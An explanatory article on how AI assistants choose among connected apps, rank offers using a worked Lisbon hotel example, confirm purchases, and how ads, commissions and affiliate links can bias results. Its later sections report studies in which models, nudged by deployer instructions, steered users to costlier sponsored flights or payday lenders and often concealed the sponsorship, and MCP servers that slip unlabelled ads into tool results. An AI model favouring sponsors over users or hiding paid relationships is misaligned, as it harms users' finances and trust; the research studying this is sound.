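# How an AI assistant should rank connected apps and ask before it buys

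## What happens between a request and a purchase

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude take requests in ordinary language and can act on them through outside services. If a user has linked the right accounts and asks for a hotel room or a week's groceries, the assistant can search, fill the basket and in some cases pay. When several services could do the job, which one should the assistant put first? And when must it stop and ask before it commits the user's money? The answers depend on the steps in such a purchase and on who makes the decision at each one.

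### Connected apps, tools and MCP

A connected app is an outside service that a user has linked to an assistant. Anthropic calls it a connector, while OpenAI calls it an app or, in some places, a plugin. Users can link an account they already have, so a regular customer of a booking site can log in from the chat and get the same membership benefits.

Each connected app offers the assistant a set of tools, each of which performs a single operation, such as "search hotels" or "place order". The distinction matters because one app can offer both harmless and costly tools. An assistant can run a hotel search twenty times without spending anything, but a single call to "place order" may cost the user several hundred dollars.

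The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives apps and assistants a common way to exchange this information. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) defines MCP as the open standard that lets ChatGPT connect to external tools and data. The app lists its tools, giving each one's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. A hotel search, for example, might need a city, two dates and a number of guests. The assistant's language model reads the list and the user's request, picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The app then runs the operation on its own computers and returns a result, which the model reads before its next step.

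The model gets information about a service only from the descriptions and results that the service's owner supplies. MCP doesn't specify which of several similar apps the assistant should call.

### One booking, step by step

Suppose a user types "Find me two nights in a Lisbon hotel for under $400," and three connected services return the same room on different terms. The figures are invented.

| Offer | Advertised price | Added fees | Total | Cancellation |
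|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $360 | none | $360 | non-refundable |
| B | $372 | none | $372 | free |
| C | $340 | $55 | $395 | non-refundable |

All three totals fall within the budget. Offer C has the lowest advertised price but the highest total. Offer B costs $12 more than Offer A but includes the right to cancel.

The sequence starts before the request, when the user decides which services to connect. The first time someone uses an app in ChatGPT, the assistant asks them to connect it and tells them what data the app's developer may receive. The assistant's maker limits this choice by deciding which apps to admit to its directory. OpenAI checks submissions against its developer guidelines.

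When a request arrives, the assistant looks for candidate services, meaning the connected apps that could meet it. Users can choose the app by naming it, as in OpenAI's example of a message that opens with "Spotify" and asks for a party playlist. The Lisbon request doesn't name an app, so the assistant decides. It passes over the user's music and hiking apps and finds three hotel services. It might also propose a service the user hasn't connected. Claude, for example, suggests relevant connectors during a conversation and lets the user add them with a click, according to Anthropic's *New connectors in Claude for everyday life*.

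The assistant then ranks the candidates by whatever rule its maker has built or trained into it. Anthropic's stated rule for Claude is to show every connected app that could help, ranked by usefulness to the user. At this stage the assistant may have no prices. It ranks the services by their descriptions and what it knows about the user, and can rank the offers themselves only after it receives them.

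The assistant gets offers by calling each service's search tool. It chooses the inputs, here the city, the dates and the $400 ceiling, but the app controls which offers it returns and how it states the price. The service behind Offer C might list its $55 of fees in a separate field or leave them out until checkout. An assistant that compared advertised prices would then mistake the most expensive room for the cheapest. Offers can also misstate what is for sale. *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, an analysis by the market-research firm Forrester, lists out-of-stock items among the failures of early shopping in chatbots and attributes this problem to product feeds with too little information about stock.

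Say the user likes Offer B. The assistant fills a cart by selecting the room and dates, entering the guest's name, and accepting or declining extras such as breakfast. It makes most of these small decisions from what the user has already told it. The app calculates the total. The user still owes nothing and can abandon the cart.

The next step is confirmation, the user's explicit approval of a specific action just before the assistant takes it. The assistant's maker decides whether the assistant asks for this approval and what it shows the user when it does. Anthropic has designed Claude to check with the user before it books or buys anything. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI first let people buy inside ChatGPT, users had to agree explicitly to each step of the purchase. The article said it was easy to imagine later versions that would buy after a single prompt, without checking back.

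An approved order can still fail at the payment step. In the original design OpenAI described, ChatGPT sends the order details to the merchant, which accepts or declines the order and takes payment through its existing provider. For a hotel room, the merchant may be the hotel or the booking service, depending on who charges the card. The card issuer, usually a bank, can also refuse the charge. Once the order and the charge go through, the purchase has passed its commit point, after which the user owes money or is bound by a booking.

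Neither the merchant nor the bank is well placed to catch an assistant's mistake. Stripe, the payments company that worked with OpenAI on the design, says agents carry the buyer's identity, payment method and purchase context into the transaction. The merchant therefore learns what the user wants through the assistant. If the assistant had picked Offer C by mistake, the hotel would have received a valid order with a valid card, and the $395 charge would have looked ordinary to both the hotel and the bank.

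Finally, the merchant issues a receipt, which the assistant may pass on to the user, and handles delivery and customer support. The receipt is often the user's first chance to notice an error, such as a wrong date. What the error costs then depends on the terms of the offer. A user who chose Offer B can cancel for free, but one who chose Offer A or Offer C depends on the merchant's goodwill.

### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

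Companies have moved the last few steps of a purchase back and forth between the chat and the merchant's own site. On 29 September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people complete a purchase inside ChatGPT. It ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard that OpenAI developed with Stripe for passing orders and payment details between an assistant and a merchant.

On 6 October, OpenAI introduced apps in ChatGPT. Booking.com and Expedia were among the seven launch partners, so hotel search was available from the first day. OpenAI offered the apps to users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and told developers they could reach more than 800 million people through ChatGPT.

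OpenAI withdrew the checkout in early March 2026, using words such as "temporary" and "scale back" in a statement to The Information, a technology news outlet. Purchases moved into merchants' apps within ChatGPT or back to merchants' websites. Few shops had joined. Shopify's software runs millions of online shops, but The Information counted only a dozen Shopify merchants live in the checkout. Shopify had told Forrester a month earlier that the number was closer to 30.

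Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) counted more than 300 app integrations but described them as hidden away and said partner companies had limited their functions. Such limits affect which steps of a purchase the assistant can complete. If a hotel service offers a search tool but no booking tool, the assistant can find offers, but the user has to book on the service's own site.

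In April 2026 Anthropic extended Claude's connectors from work software to everyday apps, including Booking.com, TripAdvisor, Instacart, Uber and Uber Eats. Its connector directory, which had opened in July 2025, already held more than 200 connectors.

Then, in the autumn, two companies gave payment back to the assistant. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal AI agent on 8 September, for adults in the United States and Canada. OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents (OpenAI calls them "dots") complete a purchase after the user has reviewed the items, the total and the card. Perez's *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* explained that the charge uses a payment token in place of the card details. OpenAI first offered Wallet to a limited number of US subscribers to its Pro plan.

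### How many people buy this way

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people had set up Muse accounts and about 25% of them used it on any given day, according to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). That is roughly 2.5 million people a day. He also said that shopping was the most common use and that the average purchase was $200, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. The spending figure deserves some caution, because Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* gives it differently, with more than a quarter of users averaging purchases over $200. People are clearly spending some money, since *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that demand had forced Zuckerberg to get Stripe to raise credit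 limits.

Merchants, however, report very few orders from AI agents. DoorDash, the American food-delivery company, had received only a few hundred orders in total from outside agents such as Muse, according to etailment's *DoorDash* (2026). The company averaged three million deliveries a day in 2025. Uber completed 320 million rides and deliveries in the last week of October, one of its busiest. AI agents placed about 500 of the Uber Eats orders and booked four of the rides, according to IT之家's *智能体叫车、点外卖“水土不服”，优步、DoorDash 高管称没多少人用*, a Chinese account of the company's earnings call. Agents therefore accounted for about one transaction in 635,000.

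Both sets of figures can be true, because they count different things. Meta counted accounts and described what people do with them. "Shopping" can include a lot of browsing, and we can't tell from an average price how many purchases people made. DoorDash and Uber each counted completed orders at their own company. If one in a hundred daily Muse users bought something, that would make 25,000 purchases a day across all the shops Muse can reach, and Uber Eats could still receive only a few hundred a week. Meta also has a reason to present its numbers favorably, since it plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse helps to complete.

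The kind of purchase probably matters too. Uber's finance chief said booking a ride takes a person about 50 seconds, according to TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off*, so an assistant can save more time on a $200 purchase that requires comparing several shops. Access also depends on the retailer, since Amazon blocks personal agents from its site while Walmart allows them in order to win business from competitors.

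Surveys from before Muse suggest that people used chatbots more for browsing than for buying. In December 2025, Forrester found that 35% of online Generation Z adults in the United States had used ChatGPT to search for products in the past month, as had 32% of millennials and 23% of Generation X. In March 2026, regular users of such chatbots in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada still reported using them less for completing purchases than for any other activity Forrester asked about.

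The Lisbon booking falls between a taxi ride and a $200 shopping trip. It costs enough, and its terms vary enough, to make comparing options worthwhile. But Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told investors that agents made a negligible share of its bookings. According to TechRadar, he guessed that many people like to research their trips themselves.

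## Choosing which services to show, and in what order

Before an assistant ranks the three Lisbon offers, it has to decide whether the conversation calls for an outside service and, if so, whether to show the user several or go ahead with one. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published rules that cover parts of this.

### When to bring in an app

An assistant can answer "What is Lisbon like in March?" without a hotel service, but it needs one for "Find me two nights in a Lisbon hotel for under $400" because a language model doesn't have today's room rates. Many requests fall in between. Someone who mentions a few days in Portugal may want prices, or may only want to talk about the idea.

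Because the model chooses apps largely by their descriptions, OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata*, a guide for developers, recommends testing those descriptions on a set of sample prompts. Some prompts name the product, some describe what the user wants without naming it, and some are requests the assistant should handle another way. The developer then tracks precision (how many of the assistant's calls to the app were correct) and recall (how often the assistant called the app when it should have). Suppose 20 of 100 prompts need a hotel search, and the assistant calls the hotel app 25 times, 18 of them correctly. Recall is 90% (18 of 20). Precision is 72% (18 of 25), because the assistant called the app for seven prompts that didn't need it.

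OpenAI tells developers to stop unwanted calls before pursuing small gains in recall. That priority also suits users, because they can name an overlooked hotel app in a few words. An unwanted call interrupts the conversation and can share information with the service. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, an app the user has enabled may use relevant parts of the conversation and ChatGPT's memory, and may see the user's approximate location.

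Anthropic's rule in *How Claude suggests connected apps* is that Claude brings up a connected app when it matches what the user is asking about. If a user has connected Instacart and asks for help with a dinner, Claude may start a grocery cart. Claude also uses its memory of what the user said in earlier conversations. If the user once mentioned having a dog, Claude can filter a search for hiking trails to show dog-friendly ones by default.

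That filter saves the user from having to mention the dog when it's coming along, but the assistant should say it has applied the filter because it hides good trails when the dog is staying home. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* gives a similar example. A user who has said they dislike clowns may see no clown outfits in a search for dog costumes, though OpenAI admits they might have been open to one.

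OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) lists conversation context, app usage patterns and user preferences as signals the company was trying out for suggesting apps. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, its current rules for developers, add that plugins with "strong real-world utility and high user satisfaction" may be suggested proactively. Unlike context and preferences, satisfaction and probably usage mostly reflect people other than the one asking. These broader signals can help filter out bad apps, such as a hotel service that loses bookings. But they don't show whether this user wants a hotel, and they tend to favor services that are already popular.

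Developers have found it hard to see any of these signals at work. On OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, an OpenAI employee described the directory listings as "fairly manual", and one developer reported that an app had fallen to one or two users a day. In May 2026, Mint's *The ChatGPT-ification of American business* reported that users typically had to connect an app and later tell ChatGPT to use it. The head of AI at Zillow, the property site, told Mint that discoverability was a top concern.

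OpenAI moved further toward automatic suggestions at its developer conference in September. Shipper's *Vibe Check* (2026) lists recommendations within conversations among the main launches. OpenAI also said it had improved the timing of those suggestions, according to Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT*. The Italian outlet remarked that a good suggestion is convenient at the right moment, but not every three messages.

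OpenAI had already seen irrelevant app suggestions annoy users. In December 2025 a ChatGPT user posted a screenshot of a prompt to connect Peloton's exercise app in a conversation unrelated to fitness. TechSpot reported that Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of an AI start-up, got the same prompt while discussing Elon Musk. Other users complained about repeated Spotify suggestions that clashed with their existing subscriptions. Many took the prompts for advertising, and subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan were especially annoyed. Daniel McAuley, the data lead for ChatGPT, replied that the prompt was not an ad and had "no financial component", but conceded that its irrelevance made for a bad and confusing experience.

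Nobody had paid for the Peloton prompt, but it still failed because a fitness class adds nothing to a conversation about Musk. A better test than payment is what the user would lose if the assistant didn't suggest the app. In the Lisbon case they would lose three real prices, and in Jin's case they would lose nothing. The bar should be higher for an app the user hasn't connected, because connecting an app suggests they want to use it. Users also need a way to refuse apps, and Claude lets them switch off a connected app for one conversation or disconnect it altogether.

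### Whether to show several services or pick one

Anthropic says that if a user has connected both Booking.com and TripAdvisor and asks for help with a trip, Claude shows both and waits for the user to pick, rather than silently defaulting to one. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT instead uses installed plugins automatically when they are relevant, and a user can choose one by typing @ and its name. The document gives no rule for a request that two installed plugins could meet, so a user who cares which one ChatGPT uses should name it.

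The main argument for showing every candidate is that users know things the assistant doesn't. They may have a voucher for one site, or distrust another because it lost their booking. Showing the alternatives also exposes the assistant's mistakes. A user who sees all three Lisbon offers can notice that the most expensive one is at the top, but would have nothing to compare if shown only Offer C.

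Showing every offer from every service can give people too much to read. Two services are easy to take in, but six travel apps with ten offers each would make a list of sixty. Few people would read past the first handful, so the assistant's ordering would still determine which offers most people considered. The interface design advice in OpenAI's *Plugins* recommends a carousel (a row of cards to swipe through) when people need to choose from "a small set" of similar options.

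An assistant can get most of the benefit of showing every offer, without the long list, by searching all six services, showing the best three or four offers, and saying which services it searched and how many offers it left out. It should also merge duplicates. All three Lisbon services sell the same room, and one entry with three sets of terms is easier to read than three entries with the same photograph. If a service returns an error, the assistant should tell the user, who will otherwise assume the service had nothing to offer.

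Sometimes a single suggestion is better than a menu. If someone standing in the rain needs a car, and one service can arrive in three minutes for $14 and another in nine minutes for $13, the assistant should suggest the first and mention the second in the same message. Booking a ride by hand is so quick that choosing from a menu could easily take up the time the assistant was supposed to save. A single suggestion is also better for routine orders, because a user who buys the same groceries from the same shop every Saturday doesn't want to choose the shop again each time.

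The assistant should treat an instruction to use a service differently from a habit of using it. If the user says "Always use Booking.com for hotels", the assistant should follow that instruction, though it might mention a large saving elsewhere. Four past bookings with Booking.com are weaker evidence of a preference. It may have been the only hotel service the user had connected at the time, or the assistant may have listed it first each time, in which case the user's choices partly reflect the assistant's own ranking. Past use is a reasonable way to break a near-tie, but the assistant should still check the other services.

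In some cases the product's design determines which service appears. OpenAI is testing a Reserve button for restaurants that can open the restaurant's own reservation provider. This seems harmless, since a diner who has picked the restaurant rarely minds which software handles the booking. The "Get Quote" button in OpenAI's *Local services request quote conversion spec* is a little different, because ChatGPT shows it beside a local business only if that business has an eligible provider with a partner plugin. A user comparing two plumbers might therefore see the button beside only one, which would make that plumber easier to hire even if ChatGPT ranked both purely on merit.

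### OpenAI's statement on ranking merchants

OpenAI was unclear about whether that kind of convenience should also move a seller up the list. When Instant Checkout launched, OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) said that "Instant Checkout items are not preferred in product results." The next sentence listed the factors ChatGPT considers when several merchants sell the same product: availability, price, quality, whether the merchant is the primary seller, and "whether Instant Checkout is enabled".

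The two sentences are consistent if ChatGPT ranks in two stages, as Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) described. ChatGPT first ranks products by relevance. If a user asks for running shoes under $100, the most relevant shoe comes first, whether or not any shop sells it through Instant Checkout. ChatGPT then ranks the shops that stock the shoe, and offering Instant Checkout affects a shop's position. On this reading, the promise applies only to the ranking of products.

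The sentences conflict if "not preferred" means what most shoppers would think it means. eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* pointed out that ChatGPT may rank a merchant with Instant Checkout above its rivals. Merchants paid OpenAI a fee on purchases made through Instant Checkout, so the shops that could benefit from this ranking factor were the ones that paid the fee.

The order of the shops can also change the price a user sees first. OpenAI now tells users that the price in ChatGPT's first response typically comes from the first merchant listed and may not be the lowest. Suppose one shop sells the shoe for $95 with Instant Checkout and another sells it for $89 without. If offering Instant Checkout puts the $95 shop at the top of the list, the user sees the higher price first.

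The two-stage reading fits OpenAI's wording better, but the promise still protected shoppers less than it seemed to. Shoppers pay a particular shop, and the promise did not cover the order of the shops.

OpenAI said it counted Instant Checkout when ranking shops "to optimize the user experience". Later evidence makes that doubtful. Walmart found that the conversion rate was three times lower for purchases completed inside ChatGPT than for those that sent shoppers to its website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). Conversion rates measure sales and are only indirect evidence of satisfaction. Instant Checkout also handled just one item at a time when it launched, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the figure doesn't support ranking a shop higher because people can pay it without leaving the chat.

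OpenAI has since changed its account of the ranking. The 2025 factors had replaced a system in which outside data providers largely determined the order of merchants and ChatGPT did not rank them by price or shipping policy, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI introduces shopping to ChatGPT with 1 billion weekly searches*. OpenAI withdrew the first version of Instant Checkout in March 2026 and wrote in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that it had not been flexible enough.

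As of early December 2026, OpenAI says that it ranks merchants on "factors like" availability, price, quality and whether they are the maker or primary seller, so there may be others. Instant Checkout is no longer listed, although OpenAI still describes it to developers as a beta for selected marketplace partners. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT tries to highlight the cheapest option it has information about, sometimes with a "Best price" label.

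OpenAI has also removed an assurance from its page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*. In late October, the page still said that ChatGPT selected product results independently and that no OpenAI partnerships influenced them. The December version says only that the results are not ads. On 13 November, between those two versions, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It takes no cut of transactions for now, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex*. The deletion doesn't prove that partnerships now affect the order, and OpenAI may simply have been tidying the page. But users who suspect that partnerships affect the order can no longer cite the assurance.

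### Defining "useful" so that someone can check it

Anthropic's rule for Claude is to rank services by how useful they are to the user. This is a good aim, but a user looking at a list can't tell whether Claude has met it. A checkable definition of usefulness lists the facts that count, so two people comparing the same offers should reach the same order, or at least find the fact they disagree about.

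The assistant should first remove any offer that breaks a hard constraint, which is a limit the user has set, such as the city, the dates, the number of guests or the $400 ceiling. It has to compare the ceiling with the total price. If Offer C's fees were $65 instead of $55, its total would be $405 and the assistant should remove it, even though its advertised price is $340. The assistant also shouldn't assume that an offer with a missing figure meets the constraints. When a service doesn't state its fees, the assistant should try to get them or tell the user that it couldn't. If no offer meets the constraints, the assistant can show the closest one, provided it says which constraints that offer breaks.

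The assistant should next compare the full cost to the user, including taxes, fees and delivery, less any discount on the user's own account. Terms such as cancellation rights, returns and delivery dates matter too, and the assistant can often put a rough money value on them. Quality is harder to measure. OpenAI warns that it doesn't verify the reviews and ratings that ChatGPT displays, so a tenth of a star's difference in rating shouldn't outweigh a real difference in price.

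The user's stated preferences determine how much each of these factors counts. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT focuses more on price when a user gives a budget of $30. What the user says today should also take priority over what the assistant remembers from last year, because someone who usually wants the cheapest room may want a quiet one before a job interview.

The definition won't always produce a single order. The assistant can't calculate whether a quieter street is worth $20 a night, so it should describe the tradeoff and let the user decide. But when one offer is at least as good as another on every count and better on at least one, any list that ranks it below the other is wrong, whatever weights the assistant used. A reviewer can spot this error without knowing anything about how the model works.

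The assistant shouldn't rank a service higher because the user can pay inside the chat, unless the user has said they're in a hurry. It also shouldn't rank a service higher because the developer wrote a flattering description. OpenAI bans tool names such as "best" and "pick_me", along with any instructions for the model to prefer one plugin over others.

Until it has prices, an assistant can check only whether each service covers Lisbon, can complete a booking and recognizes the user's membership, so it should usually search every candidate and rank the offers it gets back. If it shows a list of services first, it should be ready to reorder the list once prices arrive.

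### Ranking the three Lisbon offers

All three offers meet the constraints and are for the same room, so the choice depends on cost and cancellation terms. Suppose Offer B gives a full refund if the trip falls through, and the user thinks there is a 10% chance that it will.

| Offer | Advertised price | Total | Expected payment with a 10% chance of cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, non-refundable | $360 | $360 | $360.00 |
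| B, free cancellation | $372 | $372 | $334.80 |
| C, non-refundable | $340 | $395 | $395.00 |

The expected payment is what the user would pay on average if they made the same choice many times. With A or C, they pay the full amount whether they travel or not. With B, they pay $372 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.9 × $372 = $334.80.

Ranking by advertised price gives C, A, B. Ranking by total gives A, B, C. Ranking by expected payment gives B, A, C, the reverse of the first list.

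The choice between A and B depends on how likely the user is to cancel. If that chance is *p*, B costs $372 × (1 − *p*) on average, and A costs $360. The two are equal when *p* is 12/372, or about 3.2%, so B is cheaper on average for anyone who cancels more than about one trip in 31. A user who is certain to travel saves $12 by choosing A.

The assistant doesn't know *p* and shouldn't make up a number, but it can give the user the break-even point and let them judge whether their own chance of cancelling is higher or lower. It should also read the cancellation terms, since free cancellation often ends a day or more before arrival. If half of this user's cancellations would come too late for a refund, the break-even point doubles to about 6.5%. At a 10% chance of cancelling, B would still be cheaper on average, with an expected payment of $353.40. The average doesn't account for how much a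 loss would hurt, so someone who would struggle to absorb a wasted $360 might reasonably pay the extra $12 even if they were almost sure to go.

No honest weighting could put offer C first at any value of *p*, because it costs $35 more than A on the same terms and is both more expensive and less flexible than B. But if the user belonged to C's loyalty scheme and got 10% off the total, C would cost $355.50, which is less than A. B would then rank above C only if the chance of cancelling were above about 4.4%. The assistant can take this into account only if it knows about the membership before it ranks the offers.

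### Giving a reason for the order

The assistant should show the result of this arithmetic in a line beside the top offer, so the user doesn't have to work it out. For the Lisbon room, the line might read "$372 in total with free cancellation; the cheapest rate is $360, with no refund." This gives the full price, the term that put the offer first, and how much more it costs than the nearest alternative. The user can check each of these against the offers, and someone who is certain to travel can see that the other rate suits them better.

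If the assistant relied on something from memory, the line should also include that, for example "showing dog-friendly trails only". The user can then correct an outdated assumption before it causes a problem.

Users can't check a claim like "Best match for you." ChatGPT's product labels have a similar weakness. OpenAI explains that "Budget-friendly" might mean that reviewers often mention good value, and that the product isn't necessarily the cheapest. It is safest to fill in the line from the same figures used to rank the services. If a language model writes the line freely afterward, the reason it gives may sound sensible but have played no part in the ranking.

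## Keeping payment out of the ranking

The assistant ranked the three Lisbon offers by price, cancellation terms and the user's preferences, and ignored what a hotel or booking site might pay to be listed first. But the companies that run assistants and apps need revenue, and payments from sellers can affect the list in several ways.

### Four ways money can get in

| Source of money | Who earns it | Possible effect on the Lisbon list |
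|---|---|---|
| Advertising | The assistant's company, for showing a seller's ad | A sponsored hotel appears beside or among the offers |
| Commission | The assistant's company, when a sale goes through | Offer A moves up because it pays a share of its price |
| Self-preference | The assistant's company, when people use its other services | A service that uses the company's own checkout moves up |
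| Affiliate links | The connected app's operator, when someone buys through its link | The app returns hotels that pay it, with nothing to mark them |

Ads are the easiest of these to notice, because advertisers want people to see them. A commission isn't visible on the screen. An affiliate link looks like any other link, except that it contains a code identifying who gets paid for the sale. Self-preference may not involve a payment from any seller. The closest documented case is OpenAI's 2025 decision to consider whether shops offered its own Instant Checkout when ranking them.

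### What a commission does to the Lisbon order

Suppose Offer A pays the assistant's company a 10% commission, or $36, and Offer B pays nothing. A user with a 10% chance of cancelling can expect to pay $360.00 with A and $334.80 with B, so B is better by $25.20. If the company treats each dollar of commission as worth *w* dollars of the user's cost, A's score becomes 360 − 36*w*, and A ranks above B, despite being worse for the user, when *w* is more than 25.20/36, or 0.70.

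When two options are closer, a smaller weight on commission is enough to reverse their order. If the chance of cancelling is 5%, B's advantage shrinks to $6.60, and A ranks first once a dollar of commission counts for more than about 18 cents.

A commission does much less damage when every seller pays the same rate. If B also paid 10% on completed stays, A wouldn't overtake it until the ranking gave one dollar of commission more weight than ten dollars of the user's cost. The problem is unequal rates and sellers who pay nothing, such as a hotel that takes bookings on its own website.

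A ranking can include *w* even if nobody writes it into the software. A company could train its model on revenue or tell the model which sellers pay. The user would see Offer A at the top with a plausible reason beside it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic says that Claude takes no payment to recommend a connected app and that partnerships don't affect the order in which apps appear. It also rules out sponsored rankings, paid placements and advertising. It doesn't mention fees on completed sales, but a fee that moved an app up the list would break the promise.

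OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT and promises to keep them separate from the answers. It began testing them in the United States in February 2026 and had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Users on the Free and Go plans may see an ad below a response, while Plus, Pro and business accounts have no ads. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that a system separate from the chat model chooses the ads, using relevance and advertisers' bids among other factors. Advertisers can't rank or alter the answers, and by default the chat model can't see the ads.

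OpenAI has changed its policy on sales fees along with its checkout. Shopify merchants were due to pay OpenAI 4% of each sale through ChatGPT's checkout from 26 January 2026, compared with a typical 15% at Amazon, according to Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics*. OpenAI said the fee didn't influence product results. ChatGPT Wallet currently has no such fee, but OpenAI could add one.

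Users can check Anthropic's promise more easily, because any ad from Anthropic inside Claude would break it. OpenAI's promise depends on a separation between two systems that outsiders can't inspect. Neither promise mentions favoring the company's own services.

### Ads that arrive inside app results

Even if Anthropic keeps its promise about how Claude suggests apps, Claude can still show a list that sellers have paid to influence, because the promise doesn't bind the apps themselves. Say a hotel service has two hundred rooms in Lisbon and returns the ten whose hotels pay it the most. Claude can sort those ten by total price, but it can't rank a cheaper room that the service left out.

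Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, measured how often this happens. They looked for MCP servers, the programs through which apps offer their tools to an assistant. They gathered addresses from package registries, security-certificate logs, 41 server directories, settings files on GitHub and the documentation of 173 ad networks aimed at AI agents. On 12 November 2026 they contacted 332,130 addresses, and 101,363 listed their tools without asking for a login.

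The researchers then called only tools that appeared to be read-only, using queries that a language model had written. They searched the tools' descriptions and results for sponsored labels, affiliate codes and traces of known ad networks, and had language models check the suspected ads against the same definitions.

The researchers found evidence of ads on 579 of the 101,363 open servers, or 0.57%. Of these, 226 returned ads in response to the test queries, and the rest only mentioned sponsored or affiliate content in their descriptions. Ads were rarer still in software packages that users install on their own computers, at 52 of 122,656. Despite the 173 ad networks, operators had inserted the ads themselves on about half of the 226 servers, mostly as affiliate links. The researchers couldn't identify who had inserted the ads on most of the others.

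Few of the ads identified themselves. Among 6,499 ads:

- 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label
- 30.0% named the advertiser
- 28.7% stated the commercial relationship
- 5.5% explained why the server had selected them
- 42.2% did none of these things and weren't set apart from ordinary results either.

The destination was also hidden in 64.9% of the links. Most of those first redirected visitors through an address on the operator's own site, so an assistant would have to open the link to learn which shop it led to. EasyList, a widely used list for blocking web ads, matched only 4.5% of the links.

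When the researchers repeated a query, they got almost the same ads, but when they added an intention to buy, the ads changed substantially. The labeling within each tool stayed the same. Someone who asks to buy a suitcase may therefore see different paid links from someone who asks how to choose one, with no more disclosure.

The 0.57% figure is reassuring about the average public server, but it is weak evidence about the apps that people shop with. The researchers couldn't look inside another 159,724 addresses because they required credentials, and an app that a user logs in to would usually be among them. The census also gave a server with no users the same weight as one with millions. Pouryousef and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound.

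One proposal is to add a label to each paid item in MCP results, with separate fields for sponsored status, advertiser, reason for selection, commercial relationship and link destination. The assistant's software could display these fields next to the item regardless of what the language model wrote. At present, the label is only text that the model reads and can leave out of its answer. Operators would still have to fill in the fields honestly, although a directory could compare them with the affiliate codes in the links.

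### How models treat sponsors

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when the company deploying them tells them about its sponsors. The researchers set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site and gave them instructions that encouraged, but didn't require, favoring certain airlines. When the user asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsored one and another that cost roughly half as much. The researchers varied the user's apparent wealth and whether the model reasoned before answering, with 100 trials for each combination. They drew the sponsoring airlines at random each time so that a model's brand bias wouldn't affect the result.

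Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. The researchers recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway and, if so, whether it disclosed the sponsorship. The table gives averages across the test conditions for five of the newer models.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Didn't disclose sponsorship when it brought up a sponsored flight |
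|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus favored the sponsor least often, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned a sponsored flight. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so checking answers for lies would have missed the problem. Instead, some models described the sponsored flight more positively than the other. Grok 4.1 Fast did this about 95% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

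The models gave wealthier users worse advice, recommending the sponsored flight to them 64.1% of the time on average, compared with 48.6% for poorer users. Telling a model to consider only the customer's interests helped in many cases, but even with that instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time.

The most serious result came from a test in which the user was short of money and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in at most 1% of trials, while each of the other nine models tested did so in at least 60%.

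All of these models date from late 2025 or earlier, so the percentages don't describe the assistants people use in December 2026. The test also differs from OpenAI's advertising, because OpenAI says it keeps sponsors away from the chat model. Wu and colleagues show why that separation matters, since a mild suggestion in the instructions was enough to make most of the models act against the user's interests.

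### What a user can do about it

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, from 17% for a small Microsoft model to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B, which came out in February 2026. The payday-loan result was even worse than in the original experiments. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

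The researchers then added a short request to the user's message and measured the change across the ten open models.

| Added request | Sponsored flight recommended |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% |
| Disregard instructions to favor sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| First list every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

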